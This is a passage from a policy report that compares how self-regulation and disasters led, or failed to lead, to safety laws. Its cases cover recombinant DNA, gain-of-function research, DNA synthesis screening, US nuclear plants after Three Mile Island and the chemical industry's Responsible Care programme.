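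NIH turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4 by level of containment, prohibited some experiments and required special permission for cultures over ten litres. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) notes that they also call for a biosafety committee at each institution to oversee the work. Other federal funders adopted the same rules. The penalty for breaking them was loss of funding. In 1981, NIH withdrew grants from Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without the necessary approval.

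A company that took no federal money could legally ignore the guidelines. Drug companies said they would generally follow them, but objected to the ten-litre limit, which was far too small for production, and to revealing their plans to a committee that met in public. By 1980, NIH had a procedure for reviewing companies' plans confidentially. Eli Lilly asked permission to grow insulin-producing bacteria in larger volumes, although no law required it to. It still had reason to be careful, because it needed FDA approval to sell the insulin, and a court could treat a breach of the guidelines as evidence of negligence if someone fell ill.

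When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings and the city council asked for a halt to the riskier work. The council then appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field. After hearing evidence for months, the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards. The council's ordinance of February 1977 made these conditions compulsory for everyone in the city, including companies. Companies still came, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

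Congress considered a similar step for the whole country. In March 1977, a committee of federal agencies recommended legislation to cover private research, and members introduced more than a dozen bills that year. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted to create an independent commission with a majority of non-scientists and to let states and cities set stricter rules. Representative Paul Rogers wanted to leave the health department in charge and to override most local rules. A Senate committee approved Kennedy's bill in July, but he withdrew his support for it in September. A House committee approved a simpler bill in 1978 that would have extended NIH's guidelines to companies, but the full House never voted on it.

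Kennedy's stated reason was new evidence about the danger. Infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 had concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Stanley Cohen, one of the technique's inventors, reported that bacteria could recombine foreign DNA on their own. The bills lost momentum within months of these findings, which supports Kennedy's explanation.

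The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), doubts that the evidence was enough by itself. The Falmouth meeting had mainly examined one strain of one bacterium, and she argues that scientists presented its conclusions as reassurance about the whole field. Universities and scientific societies were lobbying hard against Kennedy's commission and circulated the findings to Congress, so the effect of the evidence is hard to separate from that of the lobbying.

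The bill's supporters also disagreed about whether it should override local rules. Universities feared a different rule in every city, while environmental groups wanted to protect ordinances like Cambridge's. Such disagreements can delay a law for years, as they did with the drug bills of the 1930s. The elixir deaths of 1937 made further delay of those bills hard to defend, but no one was known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA. The guidelines also already covered most of the research, which took place in universities with federal money. The bills would therefore mainly have added requirements for companies, which said they were already complying. This fits the forestalling model, in which voluntary restraint leaves the public with less to gain from a law.

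British experience suggests that a legal duty was possible despite the reassuring evidence and the lack of an accident. From 1978, Britain required anyone planning genetic manipulation, including companies, to notify the authorities. Ministers could impose this requirement by regulation under the workplace safety act of 1974, whereas extending the American guidelines to all private laboratories was widely thought to need a new act.

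Scientists wrote much of the American system for regulating recombinant DNA research, but the system also relied on outside pressure. Universities had to follow the NIH guidelines to keep their federal funding, and companies faced possible lawsuits, the FDA's control over their products and, until 1978, the prospect of legislation. The guidelines were easy to revise, and NIH relaxed them repeatedly from 1978 as fears faded. A statute might have kept the 1976 precautions in place for much longer. But NIH was also the main promoter of the research while it was deciding how far to relax the guidelines.

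### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger ability, such as making a virus able to spread between mammals. In late 2011, two NIH-funded teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, reported making forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets through the air. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. The pause resembled the 1974 moratorium, but this time researchers had already done the disputed experiments.

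The government again responded through funding, introducing a review policy in 2012. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and influenza and found forgotten vials of smallpox, it stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review of risky proposals, which considered only a few projects.

COVID-19 brought far more attention to risky research, but whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident is still disputed. That uncertainty makes it a weaker argument for a particular law than a poisoned medicine is. Senator Rand Paul introduced a bill in 2024 to give an independent board power over federal funding for risky research, but that Congress did not pass it.

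Presidents have meanwhile changed the rules without Congress. A stricter policy from 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. They took more than a year to replace it. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes the new policy, dated 20 July 2026, which bars federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning work with any biological agent that could produce specified high-risk results and serious harm to society. Potentially dangerous projects can still be funded after a review that includes an independent body outside the funding agency.

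Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens and experiments. Under the new one, an institution with federal life-science funding must assess all its proposed and current life-science research, train its researchers every year and monitor some projects that the government does not pay for. A breach can lead to loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility and liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. These sanctions are severe for a university that depends on federal grants but have little effect on a private laboratory that receives none, although other laws cover some of the work there.

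The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes American laboratory oversight as a mix of federal law, guidance and self-governance that varies with the experiment and the organism. Institutions still assess their own gain-of-function research first, and the funder decides whether to accept that assessment.

### Companies that make DNA

Funding conditions are less effective when researchers can buy what they need for dangerous work. They can email a DNA sequence to a company and receive the molecule by post. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook, New York, showed that they could build an infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and DNA fragments ordered from a company.

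In December 2004, Congress passed one narrow law, which made it a crime to make or acquire the smallpox virus without authorisation, punishable by 25 years to life in prison. According to Epstein and colleagues, the act covered any virus with at least 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless virus used as the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a felony.

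Partly for this reason, seven companies formed a consortium in 2006 to coordinate their screening and lobby for better-drafted regulation. They wanted a robust legal framework in place before anything went wrong, so forestalling a law was not their only aim. That summer, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, but the story showed that many companies did not always screen orders. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

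Screening begins with software that compares an order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. A specialist examines any close match, and if the concern remains, the company investigates the customer before making the DNA. The specialist's time is expensive, and its cost took up more of the revenue from each order as the price of DNA fell.

Competition over the cost of screening nearly split the gene synthesis industry in 2009. A group of German companies had drafted a code that required human experts to examine the closest matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then proposed comparing orders automatically with a preselected list of worrying sequences that would be continually updated. This would be faster and cheaper but would miss more. Critics objected that many companies already screened more thoroughly, and the two withdrew the proposal within months.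 In November, they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has since run the industry's main screening protocol. Peer pressure prevented a weaker standard when few companies were involved and the comparison between the two methods was public.

In December 2006, the US government's biosecurity advisory board had recommended mandatory screening standards and a rule tying federal funding to the use of compliant suppliers. A working group of federal agencies chose voluntary guidance instead, because it would be easier to update and would not need a new regulatory apparatus. The resulting guidance, issued in 2010, asked companies to check their customers and to screen orders against lists of controlled pathogens and toxins. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls it the world's first national guidance of its kind. The guidance focused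 mainly on whole genomes, although people could assemble a dangerous virus from smaller pieces. Ease of updating had been one reason for choosing guidance, but the government did not issue a revised version until 2023.

Jason Gammack, whose own company makes synthetic DNA, calls the voluntary scheme "largely an honor system". In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he points out that screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. One careless supplier can also undermine everyone else's precautions. Responsible firms therefore have an unusually direct interest in a law that binds their competitors.

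In April 2024, the federal government attached a purchasing condition to its life-science funding. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, recipients had to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Executive Order 14292 then told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months, and suppliers did not know what to expect in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues describe the funding requirements as countermanded, but Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, still expected a stricter standard to begin on 13 October. It would cover sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble a listed pathogen. The promised guidance on how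 to apply it had not appeared.

The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a security non-profit that wants a wider law, explains how the policy works:

- Federally funded researchers must buy only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
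- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- NIST will test suppliers and screening systems by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

The government previously relied mostly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. The new policy replaces much of this self-audit with a public check, but NIST's duties depend on available funding. The penalties resemble those for gain-of-function research, and one researcher's violation can count against their whole institution.

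*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of *Science*'s coverage of new US rules on synthetic DNA, quotes scientists who welcomed the change but found gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that an attacker could order shorter fragments from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use. It only encourages manufacturers to replace them or buy them back.

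The larger gap is in who must comply. A supplier that sells to both universities and private firms may find it simplest to screen every order, but the policy does not require this. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president can also revise the policy without a vote in Congress.

California has gone further by regulating suppliers directly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), the act that became law on 30 September bars suppliers from making or selling the covered DNA and benchtop machines in the state unless they follow the federal framework and publicly attest that they do. Penalties can reach $5,000 a day. But the act refers to the September 2024 version of the framework, which the White House replaced five weeks after the act became law. This left the state duty tied to a superseded text, which is one of the risks of adopting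 a standard by reference.

The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in January, that would have the Commerce Department require gene-synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists a separate House bill, introduced on 31 August, as waiting in committee. Both will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and aims for a law early in the next Congress. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials also called, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), for mandatory screening.

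The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require suppliers in the European Union to screen for dangerous sequences and check their customers. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on the text before it can become law.

| Rule | Whom it binds or would bind | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry screening protocol | Suppliers that join the consortium | In use, voluntary |
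| US gain-of-function policy | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Issued in July; agencies had 120 days to add guidance |
| US DNA-screening policy | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued on 5 November; full force in October 2027 |
| California's AB 1864 | Suppliers and machine makers that produce or sell in the state | Enacted on 30 September |
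| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Suppliers nationwide | Not passed |
| European Biotech Act | Suppliers in the European Union | Commission proposal |

The DNA synthesis industry regulated itself almost entirely until 2024, apart from export controls and laws on particular pathogens. It is now moving towards a statutory floor, although nobody is known to have caused a disaster with ordered DNA. Fear of what AI could help people design has added urgency, and the companies themselves are asking for the law.

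### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators have a much stronger system of self-regulation, and they work under a licensing agency. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. Operators there had recovered in time, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island.

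The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO collects reports of accidents and near misses and sends the lessons to all members. It also evaluates each plant about every two years. A team of roughly 20 people, some borrowed from other utilities, spends two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews at work. The team reports its findings to the utility's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

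The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). His title refers to the operators' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could close the whole industry. Nuclear operators share a reputation, as Lenox found that chemical companies do, but they also share some of the financial risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal liability law, each operator must help pay for an accident at any plant if the damage exceeds the owner's insurance. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor.

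Rees found that INPO used embarrassment among peers as its main sanction. At an annual meeting, its president showed the assembled chief executives one another's grades, with the companies named. An executive with a poor grade had to face people who understood what it meant and whose own companies were at risk. The utilities also had little reason to hide good practice from one another, since most then sold electricity in separate territories and did not compete for customers.

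Nuclear operators also face financial pressure from the industry's mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their INPO grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal licensing agency, requires operators to carry property insurance, so a company that left INPO could risk losing both its insurance and its licence. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no comparable insurance arrangement.

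The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the uses and limits of INPO's powers. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the reactors to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the utility that its recovery plan was inadequate and blamed senior management, and the company's leaders soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's pressure worked largely because the NRC backed it.

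The NRC also relied on INPO, sometimes more than the law allowed. In a statute signed in January 1983, Congress told the commission to issue regulations or other guidance on training nuclear workers. The commission instead adopted a policy that left training largely to INPO's accreditation programme. A campaign group sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had required something binding. The NRC issued a regulation in 1993, and operators could still use INPO's accreditation to help meet it. The voluntary programme thus gained a statutory floor, and the plants' practices changed little.

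The performance of American reactors improved greatly after INPO began work. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and almost none by 2000. Plants produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s. But the NRC had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. Every operator joined INPO, so its members can't be compared with similar American plants outside it.

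Changes in ownership may also have helped. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman found that safety did not deteriorate, and improved on some measures, after utilities sold plants to companies that could keep the profit from running them more reliably. These owners lose a great deal of revenue in an unplanned shutdown, so part of the progress may reflect a commercial interest in reliability. That interest gives them less reason to guard against very rare accidents, which may never affect output.

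Outsiders cannot easily test whether INPO's grades predict safety, because the institute keeps its evaluations confidential. In 1992, a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports that it had received voluntarily. Confidentiality encourages operators to be frank, and drug-testing laboratories wanted their internal audits kept from the government for much the same reason. But confidentiality also prevents local residents from using the grades to demand changes.

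In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised water. INPO's evaluators and the NRC's resident inspectors had missed the corrosion as it spread over several years. The NRC used powers that INPO lacked, keeping the reactor shut for two years and fining its owner $5.45 million.

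## What comparison across the cases shows about triggers

Each case involves a different combination of harm, proposal, industry and agency, so no single case can show which of these led the legislature to act. Comparing the cases can at least show which factors were present when a statute followed and absent when none did. The table first lists the ten cases whose main outcome was a new national statute, starting with the fastest. It then lists the cases handled mainly through agency rules, industry bodies or funding conditions, although Congress also passed a narrow provision on training nuclear workers after Three Mile Island. A dash means the histories contain nothing relevant.

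| Case | Deaths or scandal | Identifiable victims | Prior warnings | Bill or report already drafted | Industry's or researchers' stance | Conflicting local rules | Agency able to act | Outcome and time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | 151 dead on the *Moselle* | Passengers | Earlier explosions | Senate bill | Owners divided by 1852 | State laws, ineffective | None | Act in under 3 months; effective act 14 years later |
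| Medicines, 1937 | 105 dead | Patients, many of them children | Journal reports on the solvent | Bill from 1933 | Long dispute, mostly settled by 1937 | — | FDA, over labels only | Act in 8 months |
| Auditing, 2001 | Enron, then WorldCom | Investors | Dispute over reviews, 2000 | Bills stalled between the two scandals | Preferred peer review | — | SEC, in part | Act 8 months after Enron, 5 weeks after WorldCom |
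| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 dead | Yes | Plague order of 1995 | Existing register of transfers | Wary of the burden | — | CDC, over transfers only | Act in under 9 months |
| Thalidomide, 1961 | Thousands of birth defects | Children | FDA reviewer's doubts | Kefauver's bill | Mostly opposed | — | FDA, against a deadline | Act in 11 months |
| Plague order, 1995 | Scandal, no deaths | None | — | — | Helped to revise the rule | — | None for human pathogens | Act in 11 months |
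| Japanese reactors, 2011 | Meltdowns, mass evacuation | Evacuees | Tsunami estimates, 2002 and 2008 | Voluntary measures from 1992 | Resisted binding rules | — | Yes, but close to the industry | Act in 15 months |
| Human subjects, 1972 | Tuskegee study | About 400 men | Complaints from 1966 | Funding policy of 1966 | Preferred professional judgement | — | Health department, over its grants | Act in 24 months |
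| Investment banks, 2008 | Bear Stearns, then Lehman | Investors | SEC staff's concerns | — | Accepted voluntary supervision | — | SEC, if the banks agreed | Act in 28 months |
| British embryo research, 1984 | None | None | — | Warnock report | Wanted licensing, feared a ban | — | None | Act 6 years after the report |
| Offshore drilling, 2010 | 11 dead, 87-day spill | Rig workers | Accident reviews | Agency proposal of 2009 | Opposed | — | Yes | Agency rule in 6 months; no new safety statute |
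| US reactors, 1979 | Partial meltdown, no deaths | None | Davis-Besse, 1977 | — | Founded INPO | — | Yes | Industry body in 9 months; act on training in under 4 years |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None | None | Scientists' letter | NIH guidelines, many bills | Opposed an independent commission | City ordinances | NIH, over its grants | No federal statute |
| Gain-of-function research, 2011 | Laboratory lapses; COVID-19 disputed | Disputed | Ferret experiments | Bill of 2024 | Paused for about a year | — | Funders | Funding conditions only |
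| Synthetic DNA, 2006 | Reporter's test order | None | Poliovirus built in 2002 | Advisory board's report | Suppliers wanted a clear law | California's act | Funders | Funding conditions; no general federal statute after 20 years |

### Testing five possible triggers

A focusing event preceded the statute in nine of the first ten cases, all except British embryo research. The amount of harm matters less than one might expect. Congress acted within a year of the plague case, in which nobody died, but passed no new drilling-safety law after eleven workers died on the Deepwater Horizon.

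How a harm reaches the public may matter more. Other untested drugs had been killing and blinding American patients for years before 1937. Ballentine quotes FDA head Walter Campbell, who named dinitrophenol and cinchophen among them. Those injuries were scattered, and the drug bill remained stalled. The elixir killed more than 100 people in two months, and every death could be traced to that one product. Gaw (2015) adds in *Drugs that will take little lives* that the mother of six-year-old Joan Nidiffer sent President Roosevelt a photograph of her dead daughter. Newspapers printed the photograph and the Secretary of Agriculture included it in his report on the deaths, though nobody knows how many votes it changed.

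Having a proposal ready mostly affects how quickly a legislature acts. Bills were already waiting when the *Moselle* exploded, when the elixir deaths occurred, when news of thalidomide reached America and when WorldCom revealed its false accounts. Each event led to a statute within a year. No comparable bill was waiting after Fukushima, Tuskegee or Bear Stearns, and legislatures took 15, 24 and 28 months respectively, although the act that followed Bear Stearns also rewrote much of the rest of financial regulation. The two pathogen laws were quick for other reasons. Congress put the first into an antiterrorism bill it was already considering, and the second extended an existing register.

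But a proposal can go unadopted for years. A House committee had written most of an effective steamboat law by 1832, six years before Congress passed a weaker one. The US biosecurity advisory board recommended mandatory DNA screening in 2006, and Congress has still not required it of all suppliers.

A split within an industry can help bring about legislation, but it is not necessary, since legislatures have often acted against an industry's wishes. Western steamboat owners wanted the government to pay for inspections, and British embryo researchers preferred being licensed to being left alone. Requests for a single national rule have had mixed results. In the recombinant DNA debate, local rules gave universities a reason to seek a federal law, but also gave environmental groups a reason to resist any federal law that would override those rules.

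Loss of trust in self-policing seems to affect what a legislature sets up more than whether it acts. After Enron and Fukushima, legislators created new bodies to replace supervisors they no longer trusted. Legislatures also acted where little or no trust had been lost. Steamboat owners had no industry code to discredit, and the elixir deaths did little to discredit the American Medical Association's council, which had never examined the product. In Britain, Parliament adopted the procedures of a voluntary authority that had worked reasonably well.

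A measurable standard also matters more for enforcing a law than for passing it. The steamboat act of 1852 set a maximum boiler pressure, and the British act set a 14-day limit on embryo research. But Congress also passed laws without measurable standards, requiring that a new drug be "safe", which someone has to judge, and leaving decisions about human subjects to local committees. Inspectors can enforce a number more easily, but enforcing the wrong number may not prevent failure, as with Bear Stearns, which met its capital requirement until it collapsed.

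None of the five conditions is therefore strictly necessary. A sudden event comes closest to being so, and having a bill already waiting shortens the delay. The table also suggests a sixth condition, a gap in some agency's powers. The FDA could seize the elixir only because of its name, and the CDC could register shipments of anthrax but not stocks. Where an agency already had enough power, legislators could leave the matter to it.

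### Three cases that break the pattern

The Deepwater Horizon disaster involved deaths, months of television coverage, a discredited regulator and a proposal on file, but no drilling-safety statute followed. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports that an earlier accident, the grounding of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska in 1989, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. That spill was far smaller, and the grounding killed nobody. One likely reason for the difference is that in 2010 the regulator could make its own safety rule, so the Senate had less reason to settle its disputes over the rest of the bill, including how much oil companies should pay for spills. But the regulator did not complete that rule until after the explosion.

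In the United States, recombinant DNA research alarmed scientists and led to city ordinances and more than a dozen bills, but it had no victims, and Congress passed no statute. Britain had no accident either, yet it imposed a duty to notify under an existing act. This comparison suggests that an accident matters most where a new rule needs a new statute.

In the embryo case, the threat of a ban prompted the law, as disasters did in other cases. The law still took six years, longer than any of the nine that followed a shock. It has lasted, but one case is not enough to show that the slow start was the reason.

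### Policy windows and focusing events

In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon set out a theory of policymaking that allows for both chance and preparation. After interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in the United States, he described three streams that run largely independently: problems competing for attention, solutions that specialists have worked out, and the politics of the moment, such as the public mood and the party in power. When the streams meet, a policy window opens, and advocates can attach their solution to the problem. Many windows close before anyone uses them, which would explain why a waiting bill is so valuable.

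The popularity of multiple streams theory is weak evidence for it. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, identifies 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the theory, but also reports long-standing complaints that researchers use the same terms to mean different things. If researchers treat any law that passes as proof that a policy window was open, no case can count against the theory.

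In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or community, or reveals a possible harm to it, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention they will attract. He looked for effects over the following two years, and by that measure it is too early to judge the AI incidents of 2026.

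Some of the cases in the table fit this definition badly. The Tuskegee study harmed its subjects slowly for forty years, and only the newspaper story was sudden. Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* describes a broader scholarly usage that covers investigative books and slow epidemics as well as explosions. That usage includes more cases but is less useful for prediction, since most years contain some scandal that a later historian could call the trigger.

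According to DeLeo and colleagues, a single event usually does not open a policy window, and experience of similar events has to build up first. The steamboat explosions of 1824 and 1830 are consistent with this, as is the Enron scandal followed by WorldCom. Attention can also leave a conflict unresolved. School shootings in the United States regularly reach the top of the agenda without changing the law, because each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem.

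In the working paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) calls his own earlier theory incomplete at best. He now argues that events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but do not create a policy by themselves. Opponents of a law can also slow the process down, which gives the first alarm time to fade and people time to notice what the remedy would cost.

The economist Matthew Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, examined how members of the House of Representatives voted after Love Canal (a toxic waste site in New York), Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez*. According to a summary from his university, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), he compared 15 bills tied to these disasters with other environmental bills in a set of 380 from 1973 to 2002.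 The average member was less likely to take the environmentalist side on the disaster bills than on other bills in the same year. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to show the opposite pattern.

Kahn attributes this to environmentalists using the moment to propose more ambitious bills, which moderates then opposed. A stricter bill can lose votes even if every legislator has become somewhat more willing to regulate, so the result does not mean that disasters make legislators hostile to regulation. Kahn also found no reduction in regulation itself. His result suggests that advocates cannot count on a shock to pass whatever bill they propose.

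Kahn also suggested that regulation grows least after a shock when there are few polluters, or when fines and public disapproval can change their behaviour. American nuclear power fits the claim about few polluters. But Japan also had few nuclear operators, and it passed a statute. Congress acted after 2008 even though the SEC's scheme had covered only five banks. Five disasters are too few to support a general rule.

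### How famous disasters mislead

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in the United States, Europe and Japan. Responses to crises ranged from cosmetic measures to stricter standards and new government bodies. The concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, says that the editors mostly chose cases in which some regulatory change followed a crisis, because they wanted to study how change happens rather than whether it does. It lists crises that arguably produced little regulation, such as Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, and a major programme that followed no crisis, the acid rain controls of 1990. It also cites Carpenter and Sin's complaint that the link between crisis and regulation is so widely accepted that hardly anyone has tested it.

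An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose disasters strike 20 out of 100 dangerous industries, and five of those 20 then get a statute. Four of the other 80 also get one. A disaster therefore raises the chance of a statute from 5% to 25%, but 15 of the 20 disasters lead to none. A historian who studies only the nine statutes would find that most followed a disaster, and might wrongly conclude that disasters usually lead to laws. Calculating the actual rates requires counting the industries that got no statute.

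The finding that nine of the table's ten main statutes followed a shock has the same weakness. Nine in ten is not the chance that the next shock will produce a statute. The table contains few uneventful cases because uneventful industries attract few historians. A firm that fixes a hazard in time leaves no inquiry report or casualty list. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 would be obscure if a similar failure had not helped destroy a reactor at Three Mile Island.

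Prior warnings also do little to predict whether a statute will follow in these cases, because they appear in nearly every one, with or without a statute. Investigators search the files for ignored warnings after a disaster, but nobody searches for warnings about dangers that never materialised.

A law that follows a disaster may also address only that disaster, or it may address a different problem for which a bill already existed, as the 1962 requirement for evidence that medicines work did. Live Science's *Disaster Laws* reports that the federal mine safety act did not regulate the location of mine exits, and that this gap became prominent in 2006, when the collapse at the Sago mine cut miners off from the way out.

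Regulating quickly makes such mismatches more likely. The offshore safety rule appeared three months before the presidential commission reported on the Deepwater Horizon, and Japan's parliament created its new nuclear regulator shortly before its own commission published its findings. Balleisen and colleagues recommend permanent bodies of expert investigators to establish the causes of a crisis and propose remedies. Such a body would not have to be assembled after the disaster, when the opportunity for reform was already closing.

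## Statistical studies of voluntary safety programmes

Statistical studies can compare many firms inside a voluntary programme with many outside it that work under the same laws. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, allows this comparison because most chemical firms did not join, whereas the nuclear operators joined their own industry's programme.

### Bhopal and Responsible Care

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank overheated and released a cloud of gas over the city. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the death toll at between 3,000 and 10,000, and other estimates are higher.

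In 1986, Congress passed a law requiring American plants to report their yearly releases of listed toxic chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes these reports as the Toxics Release Inventory, with data starting in 1987. The chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

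All members of the association had to adopt the programme, which contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Members set their own targets. For example, a firm had to reduce its waste continually but could choose by how much, so a campaign to use less office paper might have been enough. Each firm's chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment. After a decade, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

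### The first test

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the Toxics Release Inventory to follow 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They used each plant's number of employees and branch of the industry to predict its emissions, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

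Large and well-known firms, like dirtier ones, were more likely to be members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members did not cut theirs faster than non-members. In one model, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990 and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have had more effect on non-members, by drawing outsiders' attention to them.

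They also measured improvement relative to similar plants. Members again lagged, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when the model gave each firm its own baseline, so it could easily have been due to chance. That version of the estimate depends entirely on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore stronger evidence that membership did not speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down.

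King and Lenox could run this test only because a statute required every large plant to publish its emissions, whether or not the plant belonged to the programme. They note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

### Why the choice to join distorts comparisons

Firms chose whether to join Responsible Care, and their reasons may also have affected their pollution or accidents. This problem, called self-selection, can bias a comparison of members and non-members in either direction. The programme looks more effective than it is if firms join because they were going to cut pollution anyway and lose little by joining, and less effective if firms that cannot easily cut pollution join for the good publicity. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as plant size, but not for managers' private intentions.

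Assigning firms to the programme at random would solve the problem. Researchers have run such experiments on auditors, but a trade association is unlikely to choose its members at random. Economists instead look for an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a firm joins but has no other influence on the result.

In an invented example, a pollution law makes it cheaper for half of all firms to join a voluntary safety programme, but does not otherwise affect accidents. Of these firms, 60% join, compared with 40% of the rest. The first group has 1.2 accidents per 100 plants a year and the second has 1.4. If the groups are otherwise alike, only membership can explain the difference. The extra 20 percentage points of membership prevent 0.2 accidents per 100 plants a year, so among firms whose decision the law changed, joining prevents 0.2 ÷ 0.2, or 1 accident per 100 plants a year.

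The division also magnifies errors. If the law had prevented 0.1 accidents per 100 plants in ways unrelated to membership, the true effect of membership would be half the estimate. No statistical test can prove that an instrument has no such side effects, so the credibility of the estimate depends largely on whether the explanation for the instrument is convincing.

### More pollution

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of a paper Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published in 2013, bases some of its instruments on a firm's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join Responsible Care, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, but that pressure should not directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions. This reasoning fails if Dow develops cleaner technology in New Jersey and installs it in Louisiana.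 Firms with only one plant need different instruments, such as whether they belonged to the trade association before it adopted the programme.

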